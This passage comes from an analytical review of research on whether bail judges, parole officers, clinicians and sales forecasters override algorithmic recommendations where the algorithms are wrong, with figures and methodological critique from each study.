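They then repeated the exercise for people below a given risk score. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%, which is the misconduct rate the city could have expected if it had followed the algorithm. Other cutoffs gave the algorithm's results at other release rates. The test for each judge is then:

judge's gap = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

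Holding the release rate fixed keeps a judge's overall strictness from affecting the comparison. A judge who ranks defendants by risk the same way the algorithm does, but wants to release only 75% of them, will override the algorithm often and still have a gap of zero. A gap appears only when the judge ranks people differently, and it is negative when the judge's ranking is better than the algorithm's.

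Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

#### Worse than chance?

These judges followed the algorithm in 82% of cases, so even random overrides should have left them with some of its advantage over the lottery. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much.

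| How 83% of defendants are released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's lowest scores | about 13.8% |
| The algorithm, with random overrides at the judges' actual rates | about 14.4% |
| A lottery | 14.7% |
| The judges' decisions | 15.9% |

Judges who override at random resemble Reviewer B in the opening example. A judge who does worse than random is overriding the algorithm mainly where it is right.

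That claim is less secure than the comparison with the algorithm. If 14.7% of all defendants would offend or miss court if released, and 15.9% of the released ones did, then the rate for the people whom judges detained would have been only about 9%, meaning the judges locked up the safer defendants. But the 14.7% is a linear extrapolation with a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.9%, judges would on average have done exactly as well as a lottery. Given the study's margin of error, the share of judges who did worse than chance could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

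The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. The average gap of 2.4 points has a standard error of 0.5. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. They also checked whether judges might have had a different aim, such as preventing serious crimes rather than missed hearings. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. The share stayed above 70% for every group of defendants they examined. These checks can't rule out every other aim, but it would take a quite unusual one to explain results this consistent.

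### Why the judges differ

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. Luck alone does not explain their success. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

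Despite this stability, predictable bad habits, such as always being too hard on people on probation, explain only a small part of the gap between the weaker judges and the algorithm. The researchers trained a model to predict these judges' decisions from the information the algorithm used, then estimated how the predicted decisions would have turned out. They would have been 0.7 points worse than the algorithm's, while the judges' real decisions were 3.5 points worse, so the judges would have done better by following the model's predictions of their own behavior. Adding details from the pretrial report, such as a missing telephone number, raised the gap explained by predictable behavior only to 1.0 points.

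Most of the damage therefore came from decisions that did not follow the group's usual pattern. The researchers think the weaker judges were reacting to private information that did little to predict risk, and that the better judges used private information that predicted it better. The better judges beat the algorithm by 1.5 points, while a model of their usual behavior would have roughly matched it. But the researchers fitted one model to all the weaker judges. If one of them is always hard on young men and another on drug users, the model will treat both habits as unpredictable. The researchers also sorted judges into the two groups by the same outcomes they then compared, which exaggerates the difference between the groups.

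Judges' reactions to arrests in unrelated cases are stronger evidence of noise. After a defendant, usually one whom another judge had released, was arrested for a serious violent crime, the share of people whom judges released fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Misconduct among those they released hardly changed. The drop was 5.6 points for the weaker judges, while the better judges showed no clear change. The same defendant would have had a better chance of release a week earlier, which is close to the definition of occasion noise.

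The economists also surveyed 28 of the judges. The better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, and less to demographic factors such as race. Good judges are hard to identify in advance, though. Of the eight characteristics the researchers tested, only a past career in the police clearly predicted performance, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group. Even if none of the eight were related to performance, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

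### When an override changes the outcome

The bail study treats misconduct as something judges predict, but judges can also influence it. The better judges ordered pretrial supervision 12.8 percentage points more often than the others, and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often. If those measures work, some of these judges may be better only at preventing misconduct, not at predicting it.

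This problem is much more serious in parole supervision. Georgia uses an algorithm to score parolees from 1 to 10 and recommend one of three levels of supervision, which officers can override. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers gave 1,254 of them stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended. After adjustments for criminal history and other factors, these people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years than those for whom officers followed the algorithm. Officers gave another 941 people looser supervision than recommended, which made no clear difference to arrests.

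Assamidanov and Powell take this as a sign that officers see things the algorithm misses. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending even among people chosen at random. Officers might also have chosen people who were already less likely to reoffend. Those they supervised more strictly were about a year older on average and had fewer past felony arrests, although they had more arrests for violence. If that is the explanation, the officers moved supervision away from the people most likely to reoffend, which would make little sense as a correction to a risk score unless they were mainly worried about violence.

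The paper describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but its regression compares people whose recommendations officers chose to override with people whose recommendations they left alone. Random assignment of officers does not make that choice random. Comparing strict officers with lenient ones, as in the comparison of bail judges, would have avoided this problem. The study is reasonable evidence that stricter overrides are associated with fewer arrests, but very little evidence about whether officers override the algorithm when it is wrong.

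### Leniency, elections and cover

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict the bail study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial, in which judges either demanded cash bail or released the person without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges went against the tool in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing its recommendation made them agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it.

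Random selection helps with selective labels here too, because it makes the share of people who would behave well if released the same, on average, whether or not the judge sees the tool. If judges release more of these people in one group, they must be wrongly demanding bail from fewer of them. So the researchers could calculate how the advice changed both kinds of mistake without knowing the total number of either. They could calculate only upper and lower limits for the tool acting alone.

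The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, whereas the Wisconsin trial evaluates the tool at its own, harsher threshold. If fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommends bail would get into trouble, a judge who waived bail for some of them at random would make fewer mistakes than the tool. The Wisconsin judges could therefore have beaten the tool just by being more lenient, much as the cautious reviewer marked down every confidence figure. The trial doesn't show whether they could tell the tool's good recommendations from its bad ones. Its figures are also interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

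Other research shows that override rates change for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm's accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct barely changed throughout. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if the algorithm advised it.

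Judges may override an algorithm less often before an election, or when following its advice shields them from blame, without trusting it more. So a judge's override rate is a poor guide to what that judge believes about the algorithm, let alone to whether the belief is correct.

### Why the hotline workers look better than the judges

The hotline study tests whether people depart from a score when its inputs are badly wrong. The bail study tests whether a judge's overrides as a whole do more good than harm when the inputs are mostly right. An overseer can pass the first test and fail the second, as Reviewer A did once the model improved. The hotline workers may have had the same problem, but the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the workers' decisions with that of the score alone.

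Fogliato and colleagues make one comparison between the workers' decisions and the score alone, and it concerns race. They calculate that if the county had investigated only the highest-scoring calls, it would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the rest. With workers deciding, it investigated 62% and 53%. The workers' judgment narrowed the gap from 15 points to 9, but without knowing which of these children were in danger, we can't say how much of that change corrected errors in the score.

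The kind of error matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks where a person could in principle find out the truth, such as diagnosis, from predictions of what people will do, which nobody can check at the time. Deciding which children are at risk is mostly prediction, but the fault introduced a mistake that staff could check, because the records contained the correct history. When the bail algorithm underestimated someone's risk, the judge usually had no such record to consult.

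The judges also had less information than the hotline workers. They generally decided from the pretrial report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The report did contain facts that the algorithm left out, and a minority of judges seem to have used them well. Hotline workers had the full records and had spoken with someone who knew the family. These two studies therefore don't show that hotline workers are better overseers than judges. The judges might have done just as well if the algorithm's error had been a false zero in a defendant's criminal record and they had had the full file.

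Access to the facts doesn't guarantee that officials will override an algorithm more often when it is wrong. Both hotline papers cite an earlier study of Maryland courts, where human error had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. When a recommendation for a violent offense was mistakenly low, judges tended to follow it and give a lighter sentence. When it was mistakenly high, they tended to discount it. This pattern suggests that the judges were leaning toward leniency, which happened to correct the mistakes that were too harsh. The high recommendations alone would have made them look good at catching errors. A fair test therefore needs errors in both directions, but the hotline fault produced very few that were too high at the point where the flag applied. An agency that plants errors on purpose can choose how many of each kind to include.

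*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts and finds high override rates but limited evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. The bail study is the most direct evidence on that question, but it covers one city with a simple points-based algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95% when they were compared with a better one, a machine-learning model trained on the same inputs.

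## Do clinicians override decision support because it is wrong?

Clinicians' overrides are easier to check than judges' bail decisions, because a patient's chart, a tissue sample or a panel of colleagues can often show afterwards whether the computer was right. Hospitals use two kinds of decision support. Rule-based alerts appear when an order or record meets a fixed condition, such as a dose above a limit. Diagnostic AI learns from past cases and suggests what is wrong with the patient.

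Clinicians override most alerts, and whether they are right to do so depends mainly on how good the alerts are. With diagnostic AI, they reject incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones. But in the two studies here that allow the comparison, they would have been right more often if they had accepted every suggestion.

### Three seconds to dismiss a reminder

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* examines a reminder at a hospital campus in Singapore. The reminder appeared whenever a physician opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click to dismiss the reminder. Between March 2017 and December 2018, 1,152 physicians saw the reminder 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all the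 reminders in under three seconds, and 13% in under one second.

The researchers gave each physician a habit strength, H, and updated it after every reminder:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + α(aₜ − Hₜ)

Here aₜ is 1 if the physician dismissed reminder t and 0 otherwise. H is in effect a running average of these responses that gives recent ones more weight. The learning rate, α, sets how far each response moves H toward 1 or 0, and the researchers tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every physician's H started at zero because the hospital had only just introduced the reminder. With α at 0.05, H reaches 0.40 after ten dismissals in a row and 0.92 after fifty.

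When a physician's H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next reminder were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The analysis compared each physician with themselves at other times, so the result doesn't come from some physicians always being more dismissive than others. Physicians also responded faster over time, taking an average of 5.9 seconds at their first reminder and 2.4 seconds at their sixtieth.

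Physicians also differed in their tendency to dismiss, with an intraclass correlation of 0.716 even after the model had accounted for habit strength (H) and the measured circumstances. By the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes, a physician one standard deviation readier to dismiss than average has about 18 times the average physician's odds of dismissing. Differences between physicians explained less of the variation in response times, where the intraclass correlation was 0.164.

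This doesn't show that the physicians were correcting errors. The reminder prompted them to assess the catheter but did not recommend removing it, so physicians who dismissed it were not responding to the prompt. The study has no data on which patients still needed their catheters.

Because of how the reminder worked, past dismissals would also predict later ones well even without habit. The reminder stopped appearing once a physician had acted on it but came back after every dismissal, and the 1,874 patients generated about 35 reminders each. A physician who had decided that a patient needed the catheter, but hadn't recorded the reason, might dismiss the same reminder a dozen times on the basis of that one judgment. A heart specialist who opens the record may also reasonably leave the catheter to the team in charge, and those dismissals would look like a stable personal tendency. The researchers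 controlled for the number of reminders, the physician's rank and the type of ward, among other things, but not for whether the catheter was needed or whose job it was. They say the study can't establish that habit caused the dismissals.

The speed is better evidence of automatic behavior, since hardly anyone can read the guideline in under a second. But a physician who has seen the reminder sixty times doesn't need to read it again, and we can't tell from the timing whether they had already thought about the catheter.

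### When most alerts are irrelevant

Alert fatigue occurs when a system issues so many warnings that its users overlook most of them, including the important ones. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by asking clinicians to review patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate.

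Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that raters judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interaction alerts alone, that share ranged from 0% to 95%. Differences in the alerts and in the raters' criteria probably explain much of this range, since doctors' judgment is unlikely to vary that much between hospitals.

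A study in a Seoul emergency department is more informative because reviewers rated both the alerts and the doctors' responses. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had three clinicians review 382 cases involving 20 medication alerts that doctors there often overrode. The alert was relevant to the patient in only 28 cases (7.3%). Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts and 15 of the 28 relevant ones. If we treat an irrelevant alert as a wrong output, the doctors' sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.7, so they were distinguishing between wrong and right outputs to some extent.

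The raters judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but a doctor who overrode all 382 alerts without reading them would have scored 92.7%. When nearly every alert is irrelevant, a high rate of appropriate responses is almost no evidence that a doctor can recognize the relevant ones.

Even the sensitivity of 1.7 is uncertain, because it depends on 28 relevant alerts and the raters often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. To count as relevant, an alert also had to have helped the doctor, so alerts that doctors followed were more likely to count.

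Going by the hospital's own log, relevance would have seemed to make no difference to whether doctors overrode an alert, since 7.0% of overridden alerts and 7.7% of the others were relevant. But the chart review showed that in at least 155 of the 182 cases the log classed as accepted, the doctor had prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours.

#### Frequent and infrequent overriders

If overriding is a habit, the doctors who do it most might be wrong more often. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) tested this with alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Among prescribers who had received more than 20 such alerts in three years, the 25 most frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of them and the others rejected 78.9%. Reviewers who did not know each prescriber's override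 rate judged 28.4% of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate, compared with 31.6% for the others.

The similarity is only weak evidence that the less frequent overriders chose their overrides no better, because the test could hardly have detected better choices. Suppose 27% of the alerts were wrong. A prescriber who overrode 78.9% of alerts at random would be right in 27% of those overrides. One who overrode the same share but caught every wrong alert would still be right in only 34%, because the other overrides would be unnecessary. The observed 31.6% lies between these figures, and with only 95 overrides in that group, the margin of error easily covers both. The difference was clearer for the diabetes drug metformin, where reviewers approved 14 of 26 overrides by the less frequent physician overriders and 11 of 53 by the frequent ones. For another common drug, reviewers approved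 a larger share of the frequent overriders' overrides, though that difference could have been chance.

More importantly, about 70% of the overrides were inappropriate in both groups. Doctors in Seoul overrode at a similar rate and were nearly always right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, over the same three years as the kidney study. Reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides by the 62 most frequent overriders appropriate. Frequent overriders were therefore right 28% of the time about one kind of alert and 68% about another, so whether an override is appropriate seems to depend more on the alert than on the person.

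#### What an override can mean

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* points out that many overrides are appropriate because doctors draw on clinical knowledge that the structured record lacks, so reducing overrides would not necessarily reduce the inappropriate ones. But the reasons doctors select on the screen don't reliably show whether they had such knowledge. In the kidney study, the most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers accepted only 58 of 180 overrides that gave this reason.

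An override can also look like habit when the clinician's reason is that the patient has taken the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear these drugs. Clinicians overrode 30% of the alerts for the slowest group and 39% for the intermediate group, so they responded somewhat to risk. Override rates varied much more between specialties, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology. Patients' past use may explain this variation better than professional habit does. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and only 4% when the patient had not, and rheumatologists presumably treat many more people who already take them.

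Some overrides postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some doctors may never have followed through, but not all of these overrides were disagreements with the alert.

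An alert can be correct about a drug without being useful for the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists judged the content of 82.7% of 647 alerts appropriate, whereas 7.3% of the alerts in Seoul were relevant to the patient. These figures come from different systems and also measure different things. If a doctor overrides a true but irrelevant warning, the override counts as correcting an error by the Seoul standard but as ignoring correct information by the pharmacists' standard.

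### Disagreeing with a diagnosis

Diagnostic AI provides a better test of error tracking, because a suggested diagnosis is usually either right or wrong. But AI isn't always more accurate than a rule-based alert. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using, and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who ignored most of those alerts would have been right, much like the doctors in Seoul.

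*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that gave the right main diagnosis for 95 of 100 eardrum images. Three professors and ten residents diagnosed the images without the AI, then again three months later with its answers in view. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's original diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these cases and rejected it in the rest. They were right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and in 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

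Despite the 31.7% figure, clinicians could often tell when the AI was wrong. The study's counts imply that they rejected at least 67% of its wrong answers and at most 16% of its right ones, a sensitivity of roughly 1.5 to 1.8. Most of their rejections were still mistaken because the AI made so few errors, as with Reviewer A once the model improved. If they had accepted the AI's answer in all 499 disagreements, they would have been right in 87% to 90% of them instead of 83%.

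Professors were more willing than junior residents to reject answers that differed from their own, and more skilled at it. They rejected 34% of these answers and were right in 42% of those rejections. Junior residents rejected 20% and were right in 17% of those rejections.

The median reading took three seconds, with or without the AI. Looking at a picture is a different task from reading a paragraph about infections, but this suggests that a three-second response to an alert isn't necessarily thoughtless.

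The exact figures may be off for several reasons. Everyone worked without the AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Clinicians also changed 33 correct diagnoses to wrong ones even though the AI had given the same correct diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to variation within each reader (occasion noise), and some of the rejections were probably noise too. Diagnoses counted as correct if they matched what two ear specialists had agreed on, and the AI was trained on labels produced the same way. If the two specialists shared a bias, the AI may have learned it, and a professor who avoided it would have been marked wrong.

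A study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer, used tissue samples as a firmer standard. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the judgments of 22 endoscopists who watched videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The AI was right in 880 of 1,034 judgments. Endoscopists went against it in 165 of the 880 judgments where it was right (19%) and in 55 of the 154 where it was wrong (36%), so their sensitivity to its errors was only about 0.5.

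Roser and colleagues attribute the decisions against correct advice to algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgment over a machine's. That may be part of the explanation, and in interviews the endoscopists often couldn't give a more specific reason for disregarding the AI than that it "did not feel right". But in 154 of the 165 cases, the same endoscopist had also been wrong about the video without the AI, so they may have misread the same tissue twice rather than distrusted the AI.

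The Seoul study and the two AI studies can be put side by side:

| | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right | Clinicians' correct decisions | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts, Seoul | 96% | 54% | 92% | Override everything: 93% |
| Ear disease AI, disagreements only | At least 67% | At most 16% | 83% | Accept everything: 87–90% |
| Barrett's esophagus AI | 36% | 19% | 74% | Accept everything: 85% |

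In each case, clinicians rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, but overriding every alert and accepting all the AI's advice would have done at least as well. A doctor who carried a habit of dismissing alerts over to the AI would therefore do badly. These percentages count all mistakes equally, though. A doctor who overrode every alert in Seoul would have missed all 28 relevant ones instead of 15, and one of those could matter more than a dozen needless dose changes.

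### How much does wrong advice change a decision?

Accurate AI makes few errors to study, so some researchers plant them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

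| Radiologists | Correct grades when suggestion was right | Correct grades when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The AI in the study was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is much worse than those in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake. The figures also don't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone, so some might have made the same mistakes without any suggestion.

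*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses for every consultation, but doctors saw them only in a random selection. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. So much of the apparent deference to the AI was doctors making the same mistake independently. The remaining difference could be chance (P = 0.09). One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

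By a rough calculation from the trial's counts, when the AI was right, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion about 64% of the time if the suggestion was hidden and 82% if it was visible. Seeing the suggestion therefore made doctors about 17 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The effect may be similar in both cases by coincidence, since the sample is small, but we would expect this if doctors gave weight to the AI's advice without being able to tell when it was good. They still benefited overall, because the AI was right more often than wrong. Doctors included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without.

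Doctors seem to respond to advice from people much as they respond to advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Doctors who know about AI can still be misled by its errors. In another trial, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, but those who received advice from a language model with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

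An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem, which leaves the overseer with nothing to override. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The study was small and included far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, but it suggests that override logs may leave out some of the most harmful cases of reliance on AI.

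### The clinician's attitude and the AI's accuracy

Some clinicians benefit from AI advice and others do worse with it. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without the AI's own estimates. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Part of this variation in effect is measurement error, but after correction for it, the half who benefited most still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

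Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Diagnostic skill did not predict it either when the researchers measured skill and benefit on separate sets of patients. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more. This was regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without AI. The same error may affect other studies that find the largest benefits among the weakest clinicians, including the ear study, which used the same 100 images for both readings.

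The AI's accuracy was a much better predictor. Radiologists' errors fell by an average of 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by an average of 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Only 371 estimates were that far off, compared with 176,130 that were within 20 points. Radiologists evidently did not discount the AI's worst mistakes enough to keep their own estimates from getting worse.

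Yu and colleagues did not test whether trust in AI explained the differences between radiologists. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, examined attitude and accuracy across 45 studies. They conclude that clinicians' prior attitudes guided how often they accepted AI advice in 10 of 11 studies, though in their results section they describe this link for only a few of those studies. They also report that wrong advice reduced performance in 9 of 10 studies.

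These counts do not show that attitude and accuracy matter equally. The studies of attitude measured whether clinicians accepted advice, and none tested whether attitude affected the quality of their decisions. The studies of wrong advice mostly measured performance, and only two of those that the review describes found directly that clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice. One plausible explanation for the findings is that attitude affects how readily clinicians reject any advice, while their sensitivity to errors depends on what they can see in the case. No study in the review measured both well enough to show which accounts for more of the overrides.

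Experts accepted AI advice less often than other clinicians in five studies, while five others found no clear relationship between expertise and acceptance. In two studies, experts were also less likely to follow wrong advice. This could reflect better judgment or just a greater readiness to reject any advice.

Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies took place in ordinary clinical work, and only one looked at how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. We therefore know very little about whether months of good advice make acceptance as automatic as dismissal seems to have become in Singapore. Jackson and colleagues cite two trials of deployed systems in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change. In the ear study, where no patient's treatment depended on the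 answer, clinicians accepted four out of five such recommendations.

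## Do forecasters adjust model forecasts where the model errs?

Forecasting suits this question better than medicine or the courts, because the model's forecast, the person's forecast and the outcome are all numbers. Suppose a model predicts that a company will sell 1,000 packs of a drug, a manager raises the forecast to 1,100, and the company sells 1,200. The model's forecast was 200 packs too low, and the manager corrected half of that error. Sales can also be observed whatever the manager forecast, whereas nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

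Sales are still an imperfect standard. They depend partly on events nobody could have foreseen, so a manager who makes half the change needed to match sales may have done as well as anyone could. And if a low forecast leads the company to make too little of a product, the product may sell out, and the low sales will make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Most of the evidence here comes from one drug company. Its managers adjusted the model's forecasts in the right direction more often than not, but they adjusted them so often and by so much that the final forecasts were slightly less accurate than the model's.

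### Three times the weight

*Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) studies monthly sales forecasts at a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands. An SKU, or stock keeping unit, is one product in one particular form or pack. Software at headquarters forecast each product's sales from its past sales alone, choosing and fitting a model again each month. Local experts received these forecasts and sent back their own. The data cover the 25 months from October 2004 to October 2006. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts relative to model forecasts?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) reports about 50 experts in 35 countries, while the 2009 paper reports 37 countries.

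The experts' forecasts differed from the model's in about 90% of cases and tended to be slightly higher. To find out what predicted the differences, Franses and Legerstee used a regression of this form:

this month's gap = constant + past gaps + past model errors + past expert errors + remainder

The gap is the expert's forecast minus the model's. Its predictors include the experts' past gaps and the model's past errors, each from one, two and six months earlier. The past gaps had about three times as much weight as the model's past errors. The 2011 paper calls this habit formation.

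Each weight measures how much the gap changes when a past gap or a past error is one pack larger. The three-to-one ratio of the weights therefore doesn't mean that habit explained three times as much of the gaps as error tracking did. If the model's errors vary three times as much as the gaps do, past errors and past gaps account for about the same amount of variation. The predictors also overlap, because an expert's past error is the model's past error plus the past gap, and this makes their weights hard to separate.

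More importantly, managers need to correct the model's error for the month they are forecasting, not last month's. A manager forecasting March sales can't yet see the March error. The software refits its model every month, so the February error may be a poor guide to the March one, and a good forecaster would then mostly ignore it. Error tracking depends on whether the March adjustment matches the March error, which this regression doesn't test.

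Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?*, give more detailed figures for the same company. They define the gap as what remains after allowing for the usual relationship between the expert and model forecasts. In their regressions, the weights on past gaps add up to 0.46 on average for forecasts one month ahead and 0.48 for six months ahead. The regressions explain 51% and 62% of the variation in the gaps, and they conclude that the experts' behavior is largely predictable.

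These percentages are weak evidence that the gaps were predictable, because a regression with nine predictors and at most 19 usable months per product would explain about half of the variation in pure noise. But chance alone would not make the weights on past gaps positive on average, so the gaps probably did persist. We don't know how well anyone could have predicted them.

### When a gap is not a correction

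In *Experts' Stated Behavior*, Boulaksil and Franses (2009) sent a questionnaire to 100 forecasting experts at the company and received 42 replies from 20 countries. Twenty experts said they used the model's forecast as an input to their own, and the other 22 said they did not. Like the graders who re-marked every exam answer, those 22 did the whole task themselves, so the gaps between their forecasts and the model's were not really corrections.

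A manager's forecasts can easily keep differing from the software's even if the manager has no habit of correcting it. If the manager gives last year's sales more weight than the software does, the two sets of forecasts will differ in much the same way for months.

Experts who used the model preferred small adjustments and thought it usually got the trend right but missed recent events in their country. Those who ignored it thought it persistently left out important variables. Their forecasts were further from the model's, stayed different for longer and were more often higher. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2008, Boulaksil and Franses report that experts who felt more confident departed further from the model.

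Franses and Legerstee could not tell which experts had ignored the model, so they looked for the same two types in the forecasts themselves. They divided the data into 194 combinations of country and product category. In most combinations, the expert's forecast differed from the model's by about 25% on average, but in a smaller group it differed by about 90%. In that smaller group, the gaps were more persistent and less related to the model's forecast, and the expert's forecast was more often the higher one. This fits what the experts said, but it doesn't prove that the experts with the large gaps were the ones who ignored the model.

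The persistence regression therefore includes both people who oversee a model and people who compete with it. For those who compete with it, the weight on past gaps is very weak evidence of how they would respond to a model error if they looked for one.

### Good reasons for the same adjustment every month

Managers who do start from the model's forecast may also be right to make the same adjustment repeatedly. If the model always forecasts 100 packs too few and the manager always adds 100, each gap between their forecasts will perfectly predict the next, and every correction will be right. Repeated adjustments may also reflect lasting private information, such as a competitor's plan to leave the market over the coming year.

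Franses and Legerstee (2013) tested this in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* by adding experts' past judgments to the statistical models. If the experts knew something that the models consistently lacked, adding their judgments should have improved the forecasts. On average, the judgments did not seem to reflect variables missing from the models, but adding the judgments could help where a model performed poorly. Experts' lasting private information may therefore explain some of the persistent gaps, but probably not most of them.

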